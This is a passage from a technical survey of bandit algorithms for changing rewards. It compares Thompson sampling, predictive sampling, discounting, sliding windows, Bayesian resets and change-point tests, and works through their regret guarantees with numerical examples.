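The first set of tests doesn't match the change model that the learners used. When the best arm moves, only two arms change: the old best one falls to 0.5 and the new one rises. The learners assumed that every arm changed and that its new value could be anything from 0 to 1, so they partly discarded evidence about many arms that had stayed the same. This mismatch affected all three rules, but perhaps not equally. The second set does match the model, and Bayesian UCB did best in one of its cases.

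None of the learners used discounting or a sliding window, so the comparison supports a choice rule but can't show that resetting beliefs is better than steadily forgetting. Active inference also had the advantage of a λ chosen by inspecting its regret in the same kinds of problems, while Bayesian UCB and optimistic Thompson sampling had no equivalent setting.

*Active Inference with People* (2026) later compared active inference with ordinary Thompson sampling, using 5, 10 and 30 arms whose rewards don't change. In one setup, the methods had similar average regret, but with many arms active inference was slower to identify an arm worth keeping after the experiment. In another, with suitable priors, active inference did better on both measures.

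### Information that expires

All three choice rules lead the learner to seek information about an arm's current reward probability, even when that information will be useless on the next trial. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) show how much reward the learner can lose this way, using a game of two coins in which heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.

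Suppose a player tosses one of two coins on each trial, earning 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.99. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. On each trial, with probability 0.99, a new coin from the bag replaces the second coin. The player knows all this but can't see when the coin is replaced. One toss reveals the second coin's type, but that coin will almost certainly be replaced by the next trial, so the best plan is to toss the first coin every time and earn an average of 0.99 per trial.

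Thompson sampling does much worse, even with perfectly correct beliefs:

1. Whatever has happened before, the second coin is new with probability 0.99, and half of new coins always land heads. The draw for the second coin is therefore 1 with probability at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495.
2. A draw of 1 beats 0.99, so the player tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time.
3. The second coin lands heads with probability at most 1 − 0.495 = 0.505 on those trials, because the random draw contains no extra information about the actual coin.
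4. The player's average reward is at most 0.495 × 0.505 + 0.505 × 0.99, which is just under 0.75.

Better change detection can't help, because the player already knows the exact change probability. Liu and colleagues note that the discounted, sliding-window and change-detection versions of Thompson sampling also keep tossing the second coin.

The other rules can do even worse. From the third trial on, Bayesian UCB uses a percentile at which the second coin's value is always 1, so it would toss that coin every time and earn 0.5 per toss on average. Exact active inference with λ = 0.5 would do the same. It scores the first coin at 0.99 for reward and zero for information, and the second at 0.5 for reward plus 0.69 for information, because a toss reveals which of two equally likely values the coin has. Active inference would choose the first coin only if λ were above about 0.71.

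Thompson sampling does worse with more coins. Suppose there are 499 coins of the second kind, each changing independently, and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. On more than 99% of trials, Thompson sampling draws a 1 for at least one of these 499 coins. The player then tosses one of those coins, which almost always lands tails, and so earns less than 0.03 per trial on average instead of 0.99. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap can come arbitrarily close to 1, the largest possible.

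They explain these failures by information durability, the degree to which a reward observed now helps predict later rewards. In a bandit that never changes, information lasts forever. If arms change at different rates, a learner should be less willing to give up reward to explore the ones that change quickly.

### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues propose a rule that takes durability into account, called predictive sampling. On each trial, the learner:

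1. Draws an imaginary sequence of all future rewards, for every arm, from its current beliefs.
2. Calculates what it would expect each arm to pay now if it knew that this sequence was going to happen.
3. Plays the arm with the highest expected reward.

If an arm never changes, an endless sequence of its future rewards reveals its reward probability exactly. The second step then gives the same result as a Thompson draw, and Liu and colleagues prove that the two methods make identical choices in bandits without changes. If an arm changes quickly, its future rewards reveal little about its current value, so the estimate stays close to the arm's ordinary mean and the learner rarely plays it just to explore.

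In the game with two coins, even if the learner assumes that the second coin will land heads next time, its estimate for the current toss rises to at most 0.51. The learner therefore always chooses the first coin and earns 0.99. It also chooses the first coin every time in the version with many coins.

Predictive sampling starts to explore a second coin that the player hasn't tossed for a long time when the coin's replacement probability is below 0.02. Direct calculation shows that the extra reward from finding a coin that always lands heads, just 0.01 per toss, makes up for the reward lost while looking for one only when that probability is below about 0.01. Predictive sampling therefore explores slightly too readily in this game, but Thompson sampling tries the second coin about half the time at any replacement probability.

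The adjustment can also fail when an arm's value changes on a fixed schedule and its rewards contain no noise. On most trials, the next reward reveals the current value, so predictive sampling explores as much as Thompson sampling even if the value is about to change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this case and leave a rigorous definition of durability to future work.

### How strong is the guarantee?

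For arms with binary rewards that switch independently, Liu and colleagues prove that the regret of predictive sampling over T trials is at most

√( ½ K T [ I(θ₂; θ₁) + (T − 1) I(θ₃; θ₂ | θ₁) ] )

Here K is the number of arms, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the reward probabilities of all arms on three successive trials, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The second term dominates in a long game. It measures how much θ₂ reveals about θ₃ to someone who already knows θ₁. It is zero if the probabilities never change, because θ₁ already reveals θ₃, and also if they all change on every trial, because θ₂ then reveals nothing about θ₃.

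This result measures regret against a weaker player than the usual definition does, one that knows all future rewards but not the current reward probabilities. In the first coin game, always tossing the first coin has zero regret by this standard, although a player who could see the second coin would earn 0.005 more per trial.

The bound is most useful when information expires quickly. In the first coin game, it limits the long-run regret of predictive sampling to about 0.0085 per trial, while the regret of Thompson sampling is at least 0.24. In a similar game where the first coin lands heads with probability 0.9, Liu and colleagues can prove that predictive sampling beats random choice when the replacement probability is above 0.78 and beats Thompson sampling when it is above 0.85.

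At lower change probabilities, the bound is not very informative. If the second coin in the original game changes with probability 0.05, the bound on the loss is about 0.34 per trial, but choosing a coin at random loses only 0.245. The bound also requires reward probabilities to come from a discrete set of values. With a Beta prior, the information terms are infinite, because an unchanged value reveals the previous one exactly. A more general version, which uses the information in the rewards, still applies but is harder to calculate.

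Every choice rule suffers steady losses in some switching bandits. Liu and colleagues give an example with two arms, each worth 0 or 1, where one arm changes on every trial and the other gets a new value half the time. The learner gains no lasting information from playing the first arm, but misses reward by playing only the second. Every rule therefore loses at least T/272 over T trials, even against the weaker comparison player.

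### Tests of predictive sampling

The simulations used arms that drifted instead of changing suddenly. Each arm's average reward moved randomly on every trial while being pulled back towards a long-run level, and a persistence setting between 0 and 1 controlled how slowly it returned. In this kind of bandit, the learner doesn't have to simulate an endless future, because a simple formula gives the variance of the future-adjusted estimates. These estimates have the same mean as Thompson draws but a smaller variance. The lower an arm's persistence, the smaller the variance and the less the learner explores it.

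Predictive sampling earned more reward than Thompson sampling over 1,000 trials in every combination tested of two arms with persistence settings from 0.1 to 0.9. Liu and colleagues then limited rewards to between 0 and 1 and added discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB, an algorithm that restarts on a schedule, and a version of Thompson sampling that assumed the arms never changed. When both arms had a persistence of 0.85, predictive sampling earned the most reward over 2,000 trials and explored much less than the others.

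Predictive sampling also performed best when the arms differed. One arm's reward had a long-run average of 0.65 and changed very quickly, while the other's had an average of 0.55 and changed slowly. In an example run, the other methods designed for changing rewards often played the slowly changing arm regardless of its current value. Predictive sampling played it less overall, but more often when its reward was high.

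These results favour predictive sampling partly because it was given the true persistence and noise settings, while the discounting and window methods used formulas based on the number of sudden changes. Those formulas suit a bandit that jumps occasionally much better than one that moves on every trial. The tests are good evidence that exploring less can help when information goes out of date quickly, but they don't show how predictive sampling would compare with well-tuned discounting or window methods when rewards jump.

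## How do discounting and sliding windows differ from resetting?

Discounting by a factor d per trial and keeping a window of the last τ trials also let a learner cope with changing rewards, but without testing for a change. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, call such methods passively adaptive because their rate of forgetting is constant. In an actively adaptive method, such as a belief reset, the rate depends on the outcomes.

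### Four standard methods

Both kinds of forgetting work with UCB and with Thompson sampling. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB, which Garivier and Moulines analysed together with their own sliding-window version. Discounted UCB replaces the number of times the learner has played arm k with a discounted count:

N_d(k) = Σ d^(t−s), summed over the trials s ≤ t on which the learner played arm k

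The latest trial counts as 1, and with d = 0.95 a play ten trials earlier counts as 0.60. The estimated reward is the sum of the arm's rewards, discounted in the same way, divided by N_d(k). The learner plays the arm with the highest value of

estimated reward + 2B√(ξ log n / N_d(k))

where n is the sum of the discounted counts of all arms, and B and ξ are the same constants as in ordinary UCB.

Sliding-window UCB uses the plain average of the arm's rewards within the last τ trials, and N_τ(k), the number of times the learner played the arm in those trials. It then plays the arm with the highest value of

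average reward in the window + B√(ξ log min(t, τ) / N_τ(k))

All arms share one window, which covers the last τ trials of the game. The preprint by Garivier and Moulines repeats the discounted count where the formula for N_τ(k) should be, but their description of the method makes the intended count clear.

In discounted Thompson sampling, Raj and Kalyani store a success count S_k and a failure count F_k for each arm, both starting at zero. On each trial, the learner:

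1. Draws a value from Beta(S_k + a0, F_k + b0) for every arm and plays the arm with the highest draw.
2. Multiplies the S_k and F_k of every arm by d.
3. Adds one to the played arm's S_k after a success, or to its F_k after a failure.

In *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, Trovò, Paladino and colleagues (2020) instead count the successes and failures in the last τ trials and draw from Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures).

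### What happens to unplayed arms

The four methods differ in how they make the learner less certain about an arm it has stopped playing. Under discounted UCB, the arm's estimated reward stays the same, because its discounted rewards and discounted count shrink by the same factor, but its bonus grows as the count shrinks. With d = 0.95, the bonus doubles about every 27 trials, so the learner always returns to the arm eventually.

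Under discounted Thompson sampling, the belief about an unplayed arm widens and moves towards the prior. Raj and Kalyani describe the arm's mean as almost constant, but their calculation leaves out the prior's counts. The mean does stay almost constant for an arm with a long record. At Beta(60,40), it only falls from 0.6 to 0.598 after 14 trials without a play. But at Beta(9,1), it falls from 0.9 to 0.83 in that time, and to 0.62 after 50 trials.

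A sliding window has no effect at first and then removes evidence quickly. Suppose the learner plays an arm on the first eight trials, succeeds every time, and then stops playing it. With a window of 20 trials, its belief about the arm stays at Beta(9,1) for 12 more trials. The belief then loses one success per trial and returns to the uniform prior by the twentieth trial without a play.

When an arm has no plays left in the window, the UCB formula divides by zero. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) points out that what sliding-window UCB does then depends on details that each implementation has to specify. If the bonus counts as infinite, the learner returns to the arm at once. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in a later paper also titled *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, force a play of such an arm in their version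 with Gaussian beliefs, which has no prior to draw from. The Beta version doesn't need this, since the learner can draw from the uniform prior.

Dynamic Thompson Sampling, an earlier method, discounts only the arm just played. Raj and Kalyani consider this better suited to rested bandits than to restless ones.

### Discounting is a soft reset that ignores surprise

Discounted Thompson sampling turns out to be a special case of variational SMiLe. Let a_t = S_t + a0 be the first parameter of the played arm's belief, and let y_t be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Raj and Kalyani's update is S_t = d S_(t−1) + y_t. Substituting S_(t−1) = a_(t−1) − a0 gives

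a_t = d(a_(t−1) − a0) + y_t + a0 = d a_(t−1) + (1 − d)a0 + y_t

This is the variational SMiLe update of Liakoni and colleagues with γ_t fixed at 1 − d, and the same holds for b. A learner with d = 0.95 therefore moves its counts 5% of the way back to the prior on each trial, whatever the outcome. Raj and Kalyani write γ for the discount factor, so their γ corresponds to 1 − γ_t here.

The equivalence holds only if the learner discounts the evidence but not the prior. If it multiplied the full Beta parameters by d, an arm at Beta(9,1) that was not chosen for 50 trials would decay to about Beta(0.69, 0.08). The mean would still be 0.9, but nearly all draws would be close to 0 or 1, which is a strange belief about an arm that may have changed.

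Duran-Martin and colleagues describe a similar pair of rules for Gaussian beliefs. One moves the mean a constant fraction of the way back to the prior mean at every step. The other uses an estimated change probability to set this fraction at each step.

### The same average forgetting at different times

It might seem that a learner that reacts to surprise forgets more overall. If it uses the correct ρ and its belief is right, it forgets at the same average rate as a learner with d = 1 − ρ. The earlier count of 1,000 trials gave this average for one belief and one prior, but it holds for any. The value of γ after outcome y is ρ q0(y) / p(y), where q0(y) is the outcome's probability under the prior and p(y) is the probability that the learner gives it, allowing for a possible change. Averaged over the outcomes that the learner expects, γ is therefore

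Σ p(y) γ(y) = Σ ρ q0(y) = ρ

because the probabilities under the prior add up to one.

With resetting, the learner forgets more after a surprising outcome. In the running example, γ is 0.208 after a failure and 0.028 after a success. If the arm still succeeds 90% of the time, γ averages 0.046 on the next trial, slightly below ρ. If the arm's reward probability has just dropped to 0.1, γ averages 0.190, almost four times ρ. Discounting with d = 0.95 forgets 5% in both cases.

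When changes are global, discounting also doesn't use one arm's outcomes as evidence about the others. In the earlier example with a second arm at Beta(60,40), discounting reduces the second arm's total count from 100 to 86 after three pulls of the first arm, whether all three succeed or all three fail. Variational SMiLe reduces it to 66 after three failures.

### Three failures again

The next table adds discounting and windows to the running example. All the trials so far were plays of the same arm, so a window of 10 trials contains that arm's last 10 plays.

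| Mean belief | Before the failures | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Discounting, d = 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.811 | 0.736 | 0.671 |
| Window of 10 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| Variational SMiLe | 0.900 | 0.786 | 0.697 | 0.623 |
| Window of 5 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| Exact update | 0.900 | 0.717 | 0.490 | 0.319 |

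Discounting by 0.95 per trial shrinks the eight earlier successes to 8 × 0.95³ = 6.86 and counts the three failures as 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 = 2.85. Adding the prior gives Beta(7.86, 3.85), with mean 0.671. Like the other rows, this one starts with the eight successes at full weight. A learner that had discounted from the first trial would have reduced them to 6.73 before the failures, and would end with a mean of 0.637. A window of 10 drops one success and gives Beta(8,4), while a window of 5 gives Beta(3,4).

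Over the three failures, variational SMiLe discards 35% of the old evidence, while discounting discards 14%. This difference explains only a small part of the gap between discounting and the exact answer. Reacting to surprise lowers the final mean from 0.671 to 0.623, and tracking separate run lengths lowers it further to 0.319.

A smaller discount factor can't lower the mean as far as a reset does. Starting from these eight successes, the lowest possible mean after three failures is 0.321, at d = 0.16, where the learner keeps little more than the latest outcome. Discounting removes outcomes only by age, so a factor small enough to remove the old successes also removes the first two failures.

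A short window comes closer to the exact answer here, but it can't reuse evidence it has dropped. Two successes after the failures raise the exact mean to 0.648. With a window of 5, the mean stays at 0.429 because each new success pushes out an old one.

### The price of quiet periods

Constant forgetting also limits how much a learner can know about an arm that never changes. One new outcome arrives per trial, and the learner keeps a fraction d of everything older, so its total evidence can never exceed

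1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d)

With d = 0.95, this limit is 20 outcomes. The uniform prior adds two counts, so a + b never exceeds 22. All arms share the 20 outcomes, so a learner that divides its plays equally among ten arms has the equivalent of two outcomes for each. A window of τ trials similarly limits the total across all arms to τ outcomes.

Suppose an arm has succeeded 100 times in a row, and the only alternative is a sure payment of 0.9 per trial. With ordinary counting, the learner's belief is Beta(101, 1). A Thompson draw from it falls below 0.9, leading the learner to take the sure payment, about once in 40,000 trials. With a discount factor of d = 0.95, the belief is about Beta(20.9, 1), and the learner takes the sure payment on 11% of trials. With a window of 10 trials, it does so on 31%.

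Learners that use the change model with ρ = 0.05 also limit how certain they become, but less than discounting does. After the same 100 successes, the exact learner gives a probability of about 0.6 that all of them came since the last change, and the remaining probability goes to more recent changes. In a run of successes, variational SMiLe's belief levels off at about Beta(39,1), which reflects about twice as much evidence as discounting allows.

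### When a change model behaves like an exponential filter

Discounting can sometimes approximate the predictions of exact inference quite well, even though exact inference reacts to surprise. Yu and Cohen's *Sequential effects* studied why people respond faster to a stimulus that continues a recent pattern, even in a random sequence. It modelled people as Bayesian learners who believe that the probability of a repetition can change, using the same change process as here. The model's predictions were close to those of an exponential filter, which is a weighted sum of past outcomes whose weights shrink by a constant factor per trial.

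To see why, let P_t be the predicted probability of a success on trial t, including the possibility of a change. With a uniform prior, the exact update can take the form

P_(t+1) = ½ρ + (1 − ρ)[P_t + g_t(y_t − P_t)]

where g_t is a learning rate, the fraction of the prediction error by which the learner corrects its estimate. It equals the variance of the belief before the outcome divided by P_t(1 − P_t), so a less certain learner corrects itself more. Yu and Cohen replace the quantities in g_t with their long-run averages. This makes the learning rate a constant 1/3, and the update becomes

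P_(t+1) ≈ ½ρ + (1 − ρ)(⅓y_t + ⅔P_t)

An outcome's weight therefore shrinks by a factor of about ⅔(1 − ρ) per trial. In data from six people, the best-fitting factor was 0.57. Yu and Cohen match this to ρ = 0.23, or a change about every four trials. The filter tracked the exact predictions very well at that value, and was even more accurate when changes were more frequent.

The approximation gets worse as changes become rarer, which matters for ρ = 0.05. A learning rate of 1/3 is correct for a learner that has only the uniform prior, and a learner facing frequent changes is never much more certain than that. When changes are rare, certainty builds up during stable periods and drops after a change, so a constant learning rate is a poor fit. In the running example, the exact learning rate rises from 0.185 on the first failure to 0.306 and then 0.350. Under discounting with d = 0.95, it falls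 slightly, from 0.094 to 0.085, because each failure adds to the learner's total evidence.

The factor of two-thirds is also too low for rare changes. When the learner sees every outcome, the Kalman filter gives the linear weighting with the smallest average squared error. Its discount factor is 0.57 at ρ = 0.23, the same as Yu and Cohen's numerical result. At ρ = 0.05 it is 0.79, compared with 0.63 under the two-thirds rule.

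### Choosing how fast to forget

The best discount factor, 0.79, is also well below the 0.95 that matches the average rate of soft resetting. A learner that forgets at a constant rate can't forget more on the trials where forgetting is most useful, so to follow jumps well it has to forget at a higher rate than they occur.

Besson and colleagues list a third way to choose d, from the theory of regret. Garivier and Moulines prove their bound for discounted UCB with d = 1 − ¼√(Υ/T), where Υ is the number of changes in T trials. The table compares the three choices, where ρ is the proportion of trials with a change. The numbers in brackets are 1/(1 − d), the maximum number of outcomes the learner can retain.

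| How to choose d | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the average soft reset | 0.95 (20) | 0.999 (1,000) |
| Regret formula for discounted UCB | 0.944 (18) | 0.992 (126) |
| Smallest error of a linear filter | 0.79 (5) | 0.969 (32) |

When changes become 50 times rarer, the first rule makes the memory 50 times longer, while the other two make it only about seven times longer. With changes every 1,000 trials, a learner with d = 0.999 would need hundreds of trials to recover from each one. The bottom row assumes that the learner sees every outcome, so its memory is probably too short for a bandit, where the observations are split among several arms.

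For sliding-window UCB, the corresponding formula is τ = 2√(T ln T / Υ). In a game of 10,000 trials, this gives a window of 27 trials if ρ = 0.05 and 192 if ρ = 0.001. Both formulas require the learner to know roughly how many changes to expect, which is the same information required to set ρ in the change model. Raj and Kalyani got good experimental results with d = 0.75, a memory of only four outcomes, but Besson and colleagues note that no theoretical guarantee covers this setting.

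A learner can also adjust its rate of forgetting from experience. Yu and Cohen did this with gradient descent, changing the assumed change probability slightly after each prediction error. The estimates approached the true values in simulations where changes occurred on at least 40% of trials. They were less accurate at the lower end of this range, and changes are rarer still in most bandit problems.

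### Assumptions, memory and drift

Discounting and sliding windows don't require a model of how changes happen. Trovò and colleagues consider this their main advantage over methods that test for changes, which often require knowing the smallest change worth detecting. The Bayesian change model doesn't require this minimum, but it assumes that new reward probabilities come from a known prior. If that prior is wrong, surprise can mislead the learner, while a constant rate of forgetting is unaffected.

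Discounting also takes very little memory and computation, since it stores two numbers per arm and updates them with a few multiplications. Variational SMiLe stores the same two numbers, and its only extra step is computing γ_t. A sliding window has to store the arm played and the result for each of the last τ trials, so that it can subtract each outcome when it expires. Exact inference without trimming needs the most memory.

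Steady forgetting suits rewards that drift. During slow drift, no single outcome is much more surprising than the others, so surprise is a poor guide to when to forget. For Gaussian beliefs, moving a constant fraction of the way back to the prior can be exact. In the constant-rate method that Duran-Martin and colleagues describe, this rule follows from assuming that the hidden value moves randomly at every step while being pulled back towards a long-run average.

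Discounting and sliding windows behave very similarly under drift if their settings are matched. For an arm played on every trial, a discounted average with d = 0.95 is as noisy as a plain average of (1 + d)/(1 − d) = 39 outcomes. The outcomes it uses are on average 19 trials old, the same as in a window of 39. If the reward probability rises or falls steadily, both estimates therefore lag by about 19 trials.

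Discounting and sliding windows differ more after a sudden change. Ten trials after the change, earlier outcomes still make up 60% of the discounted average, compared with 74% of the average over a 39-trial window. Their share remains smaller under discounting until about 31 trials after the change, when the window's share becomes smaller. After 39 trials, the window contains no outcomes from before the change, while they still make up 14% of the discounted average.

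## What regret can each method guarantee?

A regret guarantee is an upper limit on the expected reward a method can lose in any problem of a given kind. For bandits with sudden changes, the limit usually depends on the number of arms K, the number of trials T and the number of changes Υ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best guarantees are about √(KΥT), and no method can do much better in the worst case.

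### Why regret grows with the square root

Even a learner that knows exactly when each change happens can't guarantee regret below about √(KΥT)/20. It can restart at every change, which splits the problem into about Υ separate bandits of T/Υ trials each. As noted earlier, the worst-case regret over n trials without changes is at least √(Kn)/20, so it is at least √(KT/Υ)/20 for each bandit and about √(KΥT)/20 in total. A learner that doesn't know the change times can't guarantee less.

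In this worst case, the arms have nearly equal rewards and take a long time to tell apart. If the best arm is clearly better than the rest and nothing changes, regret can grow as slowly as log T. Garivier and Moulines prove that a few large changes can raise regret far above this logarithmic amount multiplied by the number of changes.

The proof starts with a game that never changes, in which one arm is clearly bad. If the learner plays this arm N times in T trials, dividing the game into N equal blocks gives an average of one play of the bad arm per block. A second game is identical except that the bad arm becomes the best one during a single block, chosen at random. The learner can notice the difference only by playing that arm, and one or two plays are weak evidence, so it will often miss the improvement and lose reward for most of the T/N trials in the block.

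With T = 10,000, a learner that plays the bad arm only 10 times does very well in the unchanged game, but it can miss an improvement that lasts 1,000 trials. If it plays the arm 100 times, it pays more for exploration but misses only about 100 trials. In general, the two regrets satisfy

regret with the change ≥ C × T / regret without the change

where C depends on the reward probabilities. At least one of the two must therefore be √(CT) or more. Ordinary UCB, whose regret is logarithmic when nothing changes, can lose on the order of T/log T in a game with just two changes, one when the arm improves and one when it gets worse again.

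Besson and colleagues conclude that a learner has to keep playing every arm, even a clearly bad one, about once every √(KT/Υ) trials. With 10 arms (K), 10,000 trials (T) and 10 changes (Υ), that means playing each arm every 100 trials, which takes up a tenth of the trials. Logarithmic regret is still possible in some easier problems. If all arms change noticeably at the same time, the learner can detect the change on the arm it plays most. If rewards can only fall, an arm can't improve while the learner isn't playing it.

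### Noise against lag

For discounted UCB, Garivier and Moulines limit the expected number of times the learner plays a given arm while another arm is better. The limit is

B T(1 − d) log(1/(1 − d)) + C Υ/(1 − d) log(1/(1 − d))

Here B depends mainly on how far the arm falls short of the best one, and C is close to 1 when d is. The learner's memory lasts about 1/(1 − d) trials. A short memory makes estimates noisy, so the learner has to keep retesting bad arms, which increases the regret counted in the term with B. A long memory slows the learner's response to each change, which increases the regret counted in the term with C.

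The table shows this trade-off for T = 10,000 and Υ = 10, leaving out the constants and logarithms.

| Memory in trials | Cost of noise | Cost of lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 32 | 313 | 320 | 633 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

The total is lowest when the memory is √(T/Υ) trials, so the best memory length depends on how often changes occur. If the learner's estimate of Υ is wrong by a factor of 100, its memory is ten times too long or too short, and the total is about five times its minimum.

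With the right setting, discounted UCB has a regret bound of order √(ΥT) log T per arm. Sliding-window UCB has a slightly better bound, of order √(ΥT log T), because it completely discards outcomes from before a change after τ trials. Summed over all arms, these bounds grow with K, although the best possible bound grows only with √K. Exp3.S, a randomized method designed for rewards that an opponent may choose, has a bound of order √(KΥT log(KT)) if Υ is known.

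The constants are large. In the same game, with ξ = 1 and a bad arm whose reward is at least 0.5 below the best, the noise term alone would allow discounted UCB to play that arm more than 68,000 times, although the game has only 10,000 trials. The limit for sliding-window UCB is about 6,800 plays. These results establish how regret grows in long games, but they are little use for predicting it in a game of this length.

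### With a constant change probability

If changes occur with a constant probability ρ on each trial, about ρT occur in T trials. Replacing Υ with ρT turns √(KΥT) into T√(Kρ), so regret grows in proportion to T however well the learner plays. The useful quantity is then the regret per trial, which is of order √(Kρ) up to logarithmic factors.

Garivier and Moulines give bounds specifically for this case. With a discount factor of d = 1 − √ρ/4, the bound for discounted UCB is of order √ρ log(1/ρ) per trial for each arm. With a window of 2√(log(1/ρ)/ρ) trials, the corresponding bound for sliding-window UCB is of order √(ρ log(1/ρ)).

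Because of the square root, making changes 100 times rarer reduces the regret rate only about tenfold. When changes are common, the limits rule out very little. For example, with ten arms and ρ = 0.05, √(Kρ) is 0.71, whereas choosing arms at random loses only 0.41 per trial if reward probabilities come from a uniform prior.

### A guarantee for exact Thompson sampling

A Bayesian guarantee bounds regret averaged over games drawn from the learner's own model, whereas the guarantees above hold for every sequence of rewards with a given number of changes. Min and Russo prove a Bayesian guarantee for Thompson sampling in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023). They extend a result for fixed rewards from *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014), in which the regret bound depends on the entropy of the best arm, a measure of the learner's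 uncertainty about which arm is best.

When rewards change, the best arm becomes a sequence, and what matters is its entropy rate H. This is the uncertainty about the current best arm that would remain, on average, for someone who knew all the earlier ones. H is low if the best arm rarely changes or changes predictably. The bound on the regret rate is

σ√(2KH)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and is at most ½ for binary outcomes. The proof combines two facts. With Thompson sampling, the square of the expected regret on a trial is at most 2σ²K times the information that the trial provides about the best arm. The information collected over the whole game can't exceed the entropy of the best-arm sequence. A learner that keeps losing reward must therefore keep gaining information, but there is only a limited amount to gain.

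If the best arm changes with probability p per trial, and each of the other arms is equally likely to replace it, the entropy rate is approximately

H ≈ p[1 + ln((K − 1)/p)]

Under global changes with a uniform prior, p = ρ(1 − 1/K), because the best arm may stay the same after a change. The table gives the resulting limits on the regret rate.

| Change probability | Two arms | Ten arms |
|---|---|---|
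| ρ = 0.05 | 0.34 | 1.19 |
| ρ = 0.001 | 0.066 | 0.21 |
| ρ = 0.0001 | 0.023 | 0.075 |
| Actual loss from random choice | 0.17 | 0.41 |

At ρ = 0.05, both limits exceed the loss from random choice, and the limit for ten arms also exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. The limits become informative when changes are rare. Min and Russo prove that when the best arm changes too quickly to follow, a learner can still compete with a less demanding sequence of choices that changes more slowly.

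The bound depends only on changes in which arm is best. In one of Min and Russo's examples, the rewards of two arms fluctuate strongly over 1,000 trials, but most of the fluctuation affects both arms equally, and the best arm changes only five times. They simulated Thompson sampling with exact beliefs and with sliding windows of 10, 50 and 100 trials. Regret depended on how quickly the arms' rewards changed relative to each other, and hardly at all on the shared fluctuations.

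This guarantee covers Thompson sampling with the exact run-length mixture, if ρ and the prior are correct. It does not cover practical soft-reset rules such as variational SMiLe, particle filters and shortened lists of run lengths, whose beliefs only approximate the exact ones. These rules have no comparable guarantee on regret. Besson and colleagues note that Mellor and Shapiro's algorithms and a later one called Memory Bandit came without theoretical guarantees, and Marković and colleagues' evidence for variational SMiLe in bandits comes from simulations. Min and Russo's analysis does not cover predictive sampling either, but that method has its own bound, described earlier.

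### Testing for a change and starting again

Regret guarantees are easier to prove for a learner that makes hard resets, because between resets it can run an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret is well understood. The proof then has to show that false alarms are rare and that the learner detects real changes soon enough.

GLR-klUCB, proposed by Besson and colleagues, combines the bandit algorithm klUCB with a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test that checks each arm's outcomes for changes. klUCB is a version of UCB with confidence limits that suit binary rewards. The learner also uses forced exploration, playing every arm at regular intervals so that the test gets new outcomes from arms that klUCB would rarely play.

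The test asks whether two constant success probabilities explain an arm's outcomes much better than one. For n outcomes since the last reset, it considers every way of splitting them into the first s and the rest, and computes

s × kl(mean of the first s, overall mean) + (n − s) × kl(mean of the rest, overall mean)

where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). It signals a change if the highest value for any split reaches a threshold. In practice, Besson and colleagues recommend the threshold ln(n^1.5/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. The test needs no change probability, no prior for the new rewards and no minimum size of change.

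In the running example, with eight successes followed by three failures, the test's highest value is 6.45, for a split just before the failures. With δ = 0.01, the threshold is 8.20, so there is no alarm. A fourth failure raises the value to 7.64, still below the threshold, which is now 8.33. A fifth raises it to 8.66, which exceeds the new threshold of 8.45 and triggers an alarm. After 100 successes instead of eight, the third failure would be enough to trigger an alarm, because the longer record leaves less doubt about the old success probability.

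With the threshold used in the proof, the probability that the test ever gives a false alarm is at most δ, however long the arm stays the same. At δ = 0.01, the test would then need about 15 failures to detect a change after 100 successes, and more than a thousand after eight successes. Besson and colleagues consider this threshold conservative, based on simulations, and use a much lower one in practice. If an arm's success probability changes by Δ, the test needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ² outcomes both before and after the change to detect it.

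Forced exploration determines how long the learner waits for those outcomes. GLR-klUCB explores this way on a fraction √(kK ln T / T) of its trials, where k is one plus the number of resets so far. With three arms and T = 10,000, this fraction is 5% at first and 12% after four resets. At 5%, a neglected arm gets one forced play about every 57 trials, so five new outcomes take about 285 trials. The fraction rises with the number of detected changes, so the learner doesn't have to know Υ in advance.

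The regret of GLR-klUCB is at most of order √(ΥKT ln T)/Δ², where Δ is now the size of the smallest change. This bound holds only if changes are far enough apart for the learner to detect each one before the next. Besson and colleagues acknowledge that their own test problems don't meet this condition. By their formula, a problem with three arms and four evenly spaced changes, the smallest of size 0.3, would have to last roughly ten million trials or more to meet it.

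Two earlier methods that combine UCB with a change test, CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB, require the learner to know both Υ and the smallest change worth detecting. Besson and colleagues also found mistakes in the published analysis of CUSUM-UCB, which uses a standard inequality that requires a fixed number of observations, even though the number is random in this case.

### A Bayesian test with a restart rule

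Run-length inference can also serve as the change test. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020) modifies the inference so that its errors are easier to analyse. Like the exact learner, the detector keeps a weight for every possible time of the last change. It restarts as soon as any later time has a larger weight than the time of the last restart.

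In the running example, the run-length weights after two failures are 0.466 for no change and 0.449 for a change on the first failure, so the detector continues. After three failures, the weights are 0.217 and 0.628, so it restarts.

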